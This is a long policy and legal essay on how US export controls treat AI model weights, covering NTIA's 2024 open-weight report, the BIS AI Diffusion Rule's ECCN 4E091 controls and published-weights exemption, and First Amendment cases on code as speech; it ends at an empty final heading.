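# NTIA's open-weight report, export controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

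## Two Commerce bureaus and how export law treats published weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a bureau of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting AI models whose weights anyone can download, at least for now. In January 2025 another Commerce bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), released the first export controls on model weights. That rule, the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" or AI Diffusion Rule, covered only the most advanced models with private weights and did not restrict published weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026, as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about chips.

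Both bureaus were working around a provision of export law that largely excludes published information from export control. The provision predates the current AI industry and does not mention AI.

### What release does

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights, the model's code and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Developers can also choose an intermediate option, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, releasing a model in stages, or attaching a licence that limits what downloaders may do, though such licences can be hard to enforce.

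Publishing a model's weights gives other people control over the model. NTIA explained in its report that anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them, or train the model a little further on new data, with far less money and skill than it takes to build a model from scratch. People can use fine-tuning to teach a model a language its developer neglected, or to remove its safeguards and share the altered copy. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, for instance with cleverly worded prompts, but the developer of a closed model can at least see what users are doing and cut them off. A developer can't do this when people run downloaded weights on their own machines.

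The developer also cannot take the weights back. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, can delete a file but not the copies others have made. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. NTIA said takedown requests might work somewhat better against very large or heavily used models, since these tend to run in commercial data centres. But a government that wants to keep weights from spreading generally has to act before the developer releases them.

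### One bureau advises, the other binds

NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, and most of its work concerns broadband and radio spectrum. It can recommend restrictions but cannot impose them.

Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed NTIA to review the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and to recommend a policy. The term refers to powerful models that people can adapt to many purposes. NTIA opened a 30-day public comment period in February 2024 and sent its report to the President in July (NTIA, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but this did not change the report's legal status because the report never had legal force.

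BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the United States. Companies must comply with these rules. BIS often issues them as "interim final rules", which can take effect while the bureau is still collecting comments.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national, abroad or in the United States, use its closed-weight models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the instrument, an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send confidentially. NTIA has no power to send one. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody worldwide (Khawam 2026,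 *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that the government had relaxed the controls and access had been restored. The Harvard essay expresses doubt that sending a prompt to a model and getting a reply counts as an export.

### From item to licence

An exporter works through the EAR in roughly this order.

1. **Is the item subject to the EAR at all?** If it is not, the exporter can stop here.
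2. **What is its classification?** BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips, for example, fall under ECCN 3A090. Items that appear nowhere on the list go into a leftover category, EAR99, and seldom need a licence.
3. **Does that classification need a licence for this destination?** BIS sorts countries into groups. The recipient and the intended use can also trigger a licence requirement, even for an item that would otherwise travel freely.
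4. **Does a licence exception apply?** If one does, the exporter can ship without applying. If none does, BIS decides on the application.

E-mailing a controlled file abroad is an export, just as shipping goods is. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts. The regulations call this a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

The chip controls are an example of these steps. In October 2022 BIS created classifications for advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to slow China's military modernisation and its use of AI for weapons and surveillance. A year later it revised these controls and extended them to more countries (BIS 2023). Under the 2023 version, BIS applied a presumption of denial to chips going to Macau or to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It generally presumed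 approval for other destinations covered by the rule, and it created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for some of the chips.

Chips always pass the first step because nobody can publish a chip, but weights are a file that a developer can publish in an afternoon.

### What counts as published

The exclusion is in section 734.7 of the EAR. The government's online text, the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, defines unclassified technology or software as "published" when it has been made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Published items are not subject to the EAR, with some exceptions. The section lists several ways of publishing, including through open libraries, at conferences, and on publicly accessible websites.

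Suppose a company in California posts a model's weights on a public website, where anyone may download them for free and pass them on, and an engineer in Shenzhen downloads them. Because the weights are published, the export-control analysis ends at the first step. The weights don't need to be classified, and it doesn't matter where the engineer lives.

Now suppose the company posts nothing and instead e-mails the same file, byte for byte, to the engineer's employer. That is an export of an item subject to the EAR, and the company has to work through the remaining steps. It might still not need a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, but BIS has rescinded it, so the answer would now turn mainly on who the employer is and what it plans to do with the model. (It would also turn on whether BIS had sent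 the company a letter.)

Giving a file to one foreign company attracts more legal scrutiny than giving it to all of them at once. One reason for this seemingly perverse result is that a licence requirement does little good for information that everyone already has. The Harvard essay also interprets the exclusion as a way of writing First Amendment free-speech values into export law.

Weights are still secret when a company starts uploading them, which raises the question of whether the upload itself is an export of unpublished technology. BIS addressed the same question for scientific papers. In an older set of questions and answers, reprinted in *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, it gives the example of a researcher who sends a foreign journal a paper on a subject that would normally need a licence. The researcher doesn't need one, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public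 by the transaction in question". The current section 734.7 has a similar effect for papers, datasets and algorithms that people submit to journals and open conferences with the intention of publishing them.

The requirement that material be available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" is harder for some AI developers to meet, because their licences for downloadable models limit redistribution. Read literally, the section would not treat such models as published, even if a million people had downloaded them.

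Publication does not always end export control, either. Encryption software classified under ECCN 5D002 stays subject to the EAR after publication unless it is publicly available object code (the form a computer runs) and the matching source code (the form programmers write and read) meets the criteria in section 742.15(b). A file posted online also remains subject to the EAR if it is ready to feed into a 3D printer or milling machine to make a firearm or its frame or receiver.

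These carve-outs show that BIS chose to create the published exclusion by regulation and has narrowed it more than once, so it could try to add a third carve-out for AI weights. The statute behind US economic sanctions bars the government from controlling "informational materials", but the Harvard essay points out that the EAR operate under a different statute with no such limit. The serious legal obstacle to adding one for weights would be the First Amendment.

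### Bernstein and the speech question

The government has tried to control the publication of code before. In the early 1990s it treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or the academic paper describing it. He sued in February 1995.

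According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the student, Bernstein, kept winning for four years. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code is speech for First Amendment purposes. That December she ruled that the arms-export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Just before that ruling, the government had moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein added Commerce to the suit. In August 1997 Patel found that the EAR's encryption rules were also a prior restraint. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed in May 1999.

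A majority of the Ninth Circuit's judges then voted to rehear the case, and the court's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) order of 30 September withdrew the panel's opinion for Bernstein. That opinion is the most famous in the case, but because it was withdrawn, it binds no court. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the district court in April 2000, and in 2003 Patel ruled for the government because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. Some accounts say instead that the two sides settled.

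Other courts adopted its reasoning anyway. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) discusses two of the main cases that did so. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that the First Amendment covered a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the code did and burdened speech only incidentally.

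None of these courts considered AI weights, and Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks that weights, unlike source code, are not protected speech. The Ninth Circuit panel protected source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It expressly declined to rule on object code. Weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot read, and people share them mainly so that computers can run them. Rozenshtein answers the objection that weights convey information about the model with an analogy from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: a padlock is the best possible explanation of how that padlock works, but nobody thinks handing one over is speech. Rozenshtein does allow for exceptions. For example, a ban could violate the rights of people who want to use a model, though most users reach models through the cloud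 and don't need the weights.

While NTIA was collecting comments, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) told the bureau that policy on open models might need tailoring to satisfy the First Amendment. CDT also led a joint letter with Mozilla, which warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". After the Anthropic letter of 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein in the 1990s, argued that limits on access to AI models raise the same speech concerns as the old limits on encryption.

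The comparison between weights and object code is hard to rebut, and a recent ruling makes it harder. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a publisher of files for 3D-printed guns challenged a state law against distributing them. The Third Circuit held in February that the First Amendment covers some code but does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The publisher lost because its complaint said too little about how anyone used the files to express anything. A laboratory that released weights alongside a paper, for other researchers to study, could perhaps show more expressive use, but a company that released them so that customers could run a chatbot would have a weaker case.

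The Supreme Court may take up the matter. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked it to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", or only code with further signs of expressiveness. The company says the appeals courts are split. In September the Court told New Jersey to respond to the petition, according to a report on a gun-rights website (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

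Even if courts ruled that weights are speech, they would still have to decide which restrictions are constitutional. *Corley* suggests that a rule aimed at what a file does can stand even if it burdens some expression. A requirement that developers get a licence before publishing looks more like the scheme that Patel struck down. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that the government build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime without waiting for the courts to decide.

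## What NTIA concluded about open weights, rival states and export controls

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that the government should restrict open weights or that "restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It also declined to say whether open weights added more risk than benefit overall, because models were changing too quickly.

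The evidence was too thin to settle what the government should do, so much depended on the default policy, and NTIA's was openness. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, watch for signs of danger, and keep the option of restricting some future models. It argued that a ban would stop researchers and regulators from gathering the evidence they lacked.

Because nobody can recall weights after release, one could easily argue for the opposite default, in which a government that doesn't know whether a model is dangerous waits before letting anyone publish it. NTIA in effect replied that good monitoring would detect dangerous capabilities before they reached open models. But the government did not yet have the capacity for it.

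### Which risks NTIA counted

NTIA looked only at marginal risks, meaning the extra risk that comes from making weights widely available. A risk had to meet three conditions:

1. It is greater for open-weight models than for closed-weight models.
2. It is greater for these models than for search engines and other existing technology, and greater than for AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition. NTIA put that cutoff at 10 billion parameters (roughly, 10 billion weights).
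3. It comes from models that developers have yet to release, over and above the models people can already download. NTIA thought this condition mattered most for proposals to restrict weights.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of risk and benefit.

The test makes restriction hard to justify. NTIA wrote in July 2024 that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. If that was right, the weapons risk did not meet the second condition, however bad an attack would be. The risk of cyberattacks was less clear. NTIA thought open models might help most with phishing in the near term, but it noted that hackers could already get powerful tools for free and might not bother to switch.

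The clearest harm NTIA described was sexual imagery. People were already using open models to make child sexual abuse material and fake explicit pictures of real people, and the developer of a closed model can block such requests more easily. NTIA discussed these image models even though they had fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside the definition it had to work with.

Comparing new open models with those already released can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each model is slightly more dangerous than the last, each adds only a little marginal risk, so a regulator might never find a good moment to step in, even if the total increase over five years is large. NTIA did warn that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

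NTIA also recognized that it might not have proof that a model's weights were too dangerous to publish until after they had been published. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, and they can infer little from those studies about more capable future models.

Most of the people who commented on this approach liked it. NTIA received 332 comments, and in notes published with the report it quotes support for a marginal-risk test from Meta, which releases open-weight models, and from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Supporters did not all expect the test to give the same result. The software company Databricks said the benefits of open weights clearly outweighed the risks, even for the most advanced models. The Johns Hopkins center, quoted in the notes to the *Policy Approaches* chapter, said it knew of no published evaluation of how much AI tools for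 designing proteins and DNA would help someone make a biological weapon.

### Rival states and the chip controls

*Geopolitical Considerations*, the foreign policy chapter of NTIA's report, is the part most closely related to export controls. NTIA uses the term "countries of concern" there, and the examples in the chapter's notes are Chinese.

Training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which the chip controls are meant to keep from rival states. But when an American company publishes a model's weights, a laboratory in a rival state can download the trained model without making the same investment in chips, and can spend the savings on applications, staff or other technologies. NTIA said this could undercut the aims of the controls.

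Export controls still constrain a country that downloads a model, because its laboratories need hardware to run the model and much more to train a successor. But they can also learn from the model's design. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the design and training methods behind Meta's Llama to build their own models, which performed about as well.

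NTIA also worried that armies and intelligence agencies might use open-weight models, which are cheap and can run where network connections are poor. Its list of possible uses includes target recognition, combat simulation, signal jamming and drone swarms. An army could also use a model without the developer knowing.

OpenAI argued in its comment that closed models are safer in this respect. It had worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models, and said this would have been impossible if they had been running downloaded weights. But NTIA thought the hackers' choice of closed models suggested that rivals may use them even when open ones are available.

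NTIA did not know how much military help rival states were getting from American open weights. It wrote that rivals could use them to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, "perhaps substantially", and that some foreign actors were already experimenting with them. But it said the marginal risk to military and intelligence research overall was unknown, as was how much American open models helped rivals' AI development, civil or military. It was also unsure how much rivals gained from open models compared with their own national security research, and thought the answer depended on the country.

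NTIA was more hopeful about how open weights could affect American influence. If good American models are free to download, other countries may build on them instead of training their own or using a competitor's. Wide use would help the United States set norms for AI. NTIA named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that actively supported open models, and thought that cooperation on open models would strengthen ties. It also hoped that developing countries with access to American models would use fewer from countries of concern. These are also predictions, and NTIA admitted that applications built on American weights would not necessarily uphold democratic values.

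NTIA also thought the United States would lose some influence by being permissive, though it might still gain more than it lost. Companies that face strict rules need technical standards for complying with them, so countries that regulate AI heavily may end up writing the standards that others adopt. NTIA also feared a "splinter-net", in which countries that ban open weights have to block foreign websites that host them.

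Much of this depends on American open models being better than the alternatives. In 2024 NTIA could write that many of them were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. If a rival state can build an equally good model or download one from elsewhere, American weights give it little extra help, and other countries have less reason to choose them.

### Export controls among the policy options

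NTIA compared three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. It listed "controls on the exports of widely available model weights" as one form of restriction. Other forms included banning publication, licensing the firms that get access to weights, and requiring developers to release models in stages.

Export controls on open weights are an odd idea, because posting a file on a public website makes it available in every country at once. To stop the export, the government would have to block publication or limit who could download the file. Such a control would work much like a publication ban, at least for developers who want to release a model to everyone.

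NTIA saw two main arguments for restricting open weights. Limits on models trained on biological data could make it harder to design and build biological weapons. Limits on the most advanced open models could keep rival states from building on them.

NTIA listed more arguments against restrictions than for them. Restrictions would make advanced models harder for outsiders to examine and would slow research, including work on AI safety. Investment and talent might move to countries with looser rules, which could strengthen rivals and give the United States less control over the weights that companies publish. A rule with a badly chosen threshold would miss some harmful models, as the small image models show. NTIA thought that restrictions on a narrow class of models might do less harm.

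Other countries could also publish similar models, in which case "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". This is a good argument against restricting a model that several foreign laboratories could match next month, but a much weaker one if nobody else could build the model for two years. The research organisation RAND made a related point in its comment, which NTIA quotes, that a government should consider which foreign actors could re-create equally capable models before it controls open ones.

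Monitoring also had drawbacks. The government would have to pay for it, companies would have to disclose sensitive information, and rival states could keep using American weights in the meantime. A hands-off policy would burden developers least, but it would leave the government less able to understand the risks. NTIA chose monitoring, but it also borrowed from the policy of promoting openness by suggesting that the government subsidise open models and fund research on them.

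### The statute NTIA named

NTIA said the government might be able to restrict access to models under existing law, "such as the Export Administration Act", or might need new legislation from Congress. It said it was not considering legal authority in detail.

In August 2018 Congress repealed all of the Export Administration Act of 1979 except sections 11A, 11B and 11C. Section 11A penalises foreign companies that broke Cold War export controls in ways that helped the Soviet bloc. Section 11B deals with illicit trade in missile technology, and section 11C with chemical and biological weapons. None of them lets the government require a licence for AI weights.

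The Act had lapsed in 2001, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explained in *Congress mandates permanent statutory basis for U.S. export control regime* (2018), and presidents had kept the controls going by executive order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 then gave the controls a permanent basis in statute, so BIS did have a law to work under in 2024, but NTIA had named the wrong one. That error matters less than the questions NTIA left unresolved. It did not work out how export controls could apply to weights that count as published, and it left the First Amendment problem to later legal analysis.

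### Collect, evaluate, act

Instead of restricting open weights, NTIA proposed a three-step procedure. The government would first collect evidence by testing models, funding research and, where it had the authority, requiring audits. It would pay special attention to closed models ahead of open ones, since open models were likely to gain similar abilities within months or years. NTIA expected the US AI Safety Institute, another Commerce Department body, to test leading models before and after their release.

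For each risk, officials would write down indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses. They would then compare the evidence with the thresholds. If the marginal risks turned out to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits, the government would either restrict weights or act further downstream, such as by controlling dangerous materials or improving e-mail filters against phishing.

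NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and open models matching it. Suppose a closed model learns to find serious software flaws in January, and open models can do the same by October. Officials have nine months to notice the ability, test it, decide whether it is dangerous and put a rule in place. After October, a restriction would do much less good because people would already have the weights. NTIA did not estimate the runway's length. By February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* had described open models as rapidly closing the performance gap, which would leave officials less time.

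Officials would also have to decide which models to watch. NTIA accepted the number of training operations as a rough first filter but warned that any threshold based on it would go out of date. It gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. That model was too small to meet the executive order's definition, but on several benchmarks it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which did meet it. NTIA wanted officials to also consider factors such as the training data, the number of people using a model and its performance on particular tasks.

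### The appendix matrix

NTIA worked through one risk in an appendix: that AI helps a malicious person inside the United States to make a weapon. Officials would ask how much expertise the person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and how hard it is to get the materials. They would look up the two answers in a grid and find the responses to consider:

- 0: do nothing
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of models
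- 2: restrict specific materials
- 3: put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models with certain kinds of data, such as biological data

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctoral degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
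| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In NTIA's example, testers find that someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with a language model's help. A specialty supplier sells the materials, and no law restricts the sale. The grid's entry for this case is "1 or 2", meaning the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If the person needed a doctorate, the only option in the grid would be to restrict the materials. If an average person could make the weapon and the law already regulated the supplier heavily, the only option would be to restrict the models.

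NTIA meant the grid to show how officials might reason, and did not propose these thresholds as policy. Even so, restricting models appears as a response in 11 of the 16 boxes, which is surprising because NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" first. Officials using the grid also ask what a person can do with a foundation model, but not whether open weights make the problem worse, which is the central comparison in the marginal-risk test. Response 1 covers open and closed models alike.

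The appendix has no grid for rival states. Such a grid would be harder to write, since a foreign army doesn't depend on local sellers, and NTIA had already said it did not know how much American open weights were helping those states.

### Reactions and the fate of the monitoring

Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, told the Associated Press that the report took "a more balanced view" than the strong worries about AI of a year earlier (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*). Supporters of open models were pleased. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying that NTIA had "correctly concluded" that the evidence did not yet justify new restrictions. Mozilla wanted the government to put more money into open-source AI.

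Some groups had wanted stricter measures. In March 2024 the Center for AI Policy, in *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), asked NTIA to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. It also asked for better monitoring and forecasting, which NTIA did recommend.

A bipartisan House task force took a similar position in December 2024. It found limited evidence for restricting open models and recommended that Congress keep monitoring their risks, according to Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*. Mozilla (2024) said the finding echoed NTIA's.

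It is unclear whether the government built the monitoring programme. NTIA wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and NTIA had no power to make other agencies develop it. The executive order that commissioned the report remained in force for less than six months after publication. If no agency set indicators and thresholds, the government followed NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights without the early warning meant to make that advice safe.

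## How the AI Diffusion Rule controlled closed weights and exempted published ones

BIS finished the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration, less than six months after NTIA's report. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) deals mostly with advanced chips, but BIS treated chips and model weights as parts of one plan, since guarding the chips does little good if a rival state can easily get the finished models.

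BIS was concerned about model weights because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere in moments. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights once could keep the model's abilities permanently, and the government would struggle to stop further copies. These risks are at least as great for weights that a developer publishes, but BIS exempted those.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

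ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and sorting the training data did not.

BIS used the number of operations used to train a model as a proxy for its capability, because models of the same design generally get better with more computation. It said it would consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models trained with fewer were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts also expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

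The threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some of the models BIS considered dangerous. One of its examples is a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, and a developer can build a specialised model of that kind with far fewer operations.

A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, unless a licence exception applied. BIS created an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These companies could receive controlled weights anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. American developers could therefore keep weights in their own data centres in Brazil, for example.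 BIS thought they might need to store weights abroad to serve foreign customers well. The list did not include Poland or the Philippines, which NTIA had named as supporters of open models.

An exporter using the exception had to make sure the recipient had taken certain security measures to keep the weights from leaking. BIS set these out in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. It gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

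BIS would have presumed approval of licence applications for controlled weights going to destinations on the allied list, and denial for all others, which made up most of the world. It set out this policy on page 4555, but contradicted it on page 4554, where it wrote that it would apply a presumption of denial to "every license application" for those weights. Page 4555 is the better guide because BIS explained the controls in detail there and cited paragraph (b)(14) of section 742.6, which is in the part on review policies. On page 4554 it cited paragraph (a)(12), which is in the part on licence requirements.

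Here is how the controls would have applied to an American developer of a closed model above the threshold:

| Recipient of the weights | Licence exception | If the developer had to apply |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own data centre in Brazil | Yes, with the security measures | Not needed |
| A German company's office in India | Yes, with the security measures | Not needed |
| A Brazilian bank's office in Berlin | No | Presumption of approval |
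| The same bank in São Paulo | No | Presumption of denial |
| A Chinese company in Shanghai | No | Presumption of denial |

The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States. If a company in Abu Dhabi trained a closed model above the threshold on chips subject to the EAR, the weights were subject to the EAR too, even if the company later fine-tuned the model on other chips. BIS justified this by pointing out that training a model that large required advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

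BIS also warned American cloud companies that a foreign company might have its US subsidiary rent computing power, train a large model in the United States, and then send the weights home. BIS told cloud companies to ask such customers whether they planned to export the model. A cloud company that ignored the warning risked aiding a violation.

The rule put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or programming interface. Companies headquartered in the United States or the listed countries also needed no licence to share weights with their own foreign employees.

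### Where BIS exempted published weights

On page 4547, BIS wrote that, "consistent with its general practice", it would not require a licence to export the weights of open-weight models, and it cited NTIA's report in support. This was a matter of law as well as practice, because section 734.7 already put published technology outside the EAR and BIS had classed weights as technology (the "E" in 4E091).

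Note 1 to ECCN 4E091 repeated the exemption in the control list. It excluded the weights of any model that a developer had "published", as defined in section 734.7(a). This changed little for ordinary releases, but the definition requires that others be free to redistribute the weights, so a very large downloadable model could still have been controlled if its licence restricted redistribution.

BIS also put an "Exemption for Intentional Publication" in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, alongside the storage conditions. Without such an exemption, a developer preparing to publish a model's weights might have had to keep them under tight security until the day of release.

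BIS gave its reasons for exempting published weights in the preamble's section on model weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a control would not have applied to any open model it knew of. It also judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because they were trained with less computing power and partly because developers of closed models had not shared their algorithmic advances.

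BIS also thought open weights did a lot of good. Small research groups could use them to study safety and build defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could make products that needed expertise the big developers lacked, and BIS noted that small companies had built many of the leading translation apps on open-weight models. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for risks.

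BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now". It wrote that it was "not today" imposing controls on open weights, but that the government would keep monitoring the risks and consider what to do if they grew. A company planning a very large open model for 2027 would have been unwise to count on the exemption lasting.

To end the exemption, BIS would have had to delete Note 1 and also add a carve-out for weights to section 734.7, and the carve-out would have carried a First Amendment risk.

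### How the threshold moved

BIS also exempted some closed models. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download, so it wrote Note 2, which allowed the threshold to rise above 10^26 as published models improved.

The comparison in Note 2 required officials or exporters to identify the most advanced published model, using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and then estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model. ECCN 4E091 did not control closed models trained with fewer operations than that estimate.

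Suppose an American company has a closed model trained with 3 x 10^26 operations, and matching the best published model would take only 4 x 10^25. The ordinary threshold of 10^26 applies, so the company's model is controlled. Then somebody publishes a model trained with 4 x 10^26 operations. If matching it takes that many, the threshold rises to 4 x 10^26 and the company's unchanged model drops out of ECCN 4E091. The company can now send its weights to the bank in São Paulo without a licence under that classification.

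But the threshold depends on how many operations a competent developer would need to match the published model, not how many its own developer used. If its developer trained it wastefully and a competent rival could match it with 2 x 10^26 operations, the threshold rises only to 2 x 10^26, so the company's model stays controlled.

BIS also had to deal with people who download a published model and train it further. The resulting weights are unpublished, and the extra training adds to the model's total operations. A small company that fine-tuned a huge open model and kept the result private could have ended up with a controlled item. BIS explained that Note 1 therefore allowed further training of up to 2 x 10^25 operations, or 25 per cent of the operations defined in Note 2, whichever was higher. The 25 per cent limit is higher when matching the best published model takes more than 8 x 10^25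 operations.

| Operations needed to match the best published model | Threshold for closed models | Closed model of 3 x 10^26 | Further training allowed on a published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 x 10^25 | 10^26 | Controlled | 2 x 10^25 |
| 2 x 10^26 | 2 x 10^26 | Controlled | 5 x 10^25 |
| 4 x 10^26 | 4 x 10^26 | Not controlled | 10^26 |

The second step would have caused arguments because developers differ in how efficiently they train and the best methods are often secret, so two experts could give very different estimates of what it takes to match a model. A company could classify its own model, relying on guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

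The published model did not have to be American, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened American export controls by releasing a good enough model. This follows from BIS's reasoning that once a model is available everywhere, restricting a weaker one protects very little.

### How far NTIA's report supports the exemption

The report does support BIS's main decision. NTIA had advised against restricting open weights for the time being and had described many of the same benefits. BIS also followed NTIA in keeping the option to act later.

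NTIA had declined to say whether open weights did more good than harm overall, but BIS "determined" that, for the moment, they did more good. BIS could not have got that conclusion from NTIA. It may still have been right, and it had another half-year of evidence and advice from the intelligence agencies.

The report is also weak support for the claim about "general practice", because NTIA did not study how BIS licenses exports.

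BIS cited NTIA again for the statement that the government would "continue to actively monitor" the risks of open weights. BIS implied that this monitoring was already under way, although NTIA had said the government lacked the capacity for much of it.

NTIA thought the gap between open and closed models gave it time to decide whether to restrict open weights, while BIS treated the gap as a reason not to restrict them. If open models caught up, the only automatic effect under BIS's rule would have been to free more closed models from control. Any restriction on open weights would have needed a separate decision, and BIS named no ability or test score that would trigger one.

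In explaining the exemption, BIS did not mention NTIA's worry that rival states could use American open weights to get around the chip controls. This omission is odd in a rule mostly about chips. BIS could have answered that the best open models were not yet good enough to matter much, but that would hold only while open models trailed closed ones.

### Sending weights to one customer or to everyone

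Under the rule, a developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of a controlled model to a bank in São Paulo, and BIS would probably have refused. The same developer could have published the weights without a licence, and anyone could then have downloaded them, including the bank and the Chinese army.

In BIS's defence, developers would rarely have wanted to publish their weights just to avoid needing a licence. BIS described weights as potentially the most valuable and closely guarded part of a model. A company that spends heavily on training and earns its money by selling access has little reason to give them away, especially when it can serve the bank through an API without a licence.

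Publication also has benefits that a private sale lacks. Outside researchers can test a published model, small companies can build on it, and defenders get it at the same time as attackers. If the developer sends the weights to one bank, only the bank gains, and thieves have one more place to steal them from. A government could sensibly restrict private sales and permit publication if it thought the benefits of publication were large enough.

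This defence describes fairly well how companies behaved in January 2025, but it is much weaker as a general principle, because the exemption made sense only while nobody wanted to publish the most dangerous models. Some companies do publish expensive models, whether to win users or to undercut competitors, and the rule would have let them publish one far above the threshold. BIS wrote that even one case of diversion could be extremely dangerous. If that is true of a particular model, publishing its weights is worse than selling them to a bank, whatever the benefits to translation apps.

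### Rescission and the law since

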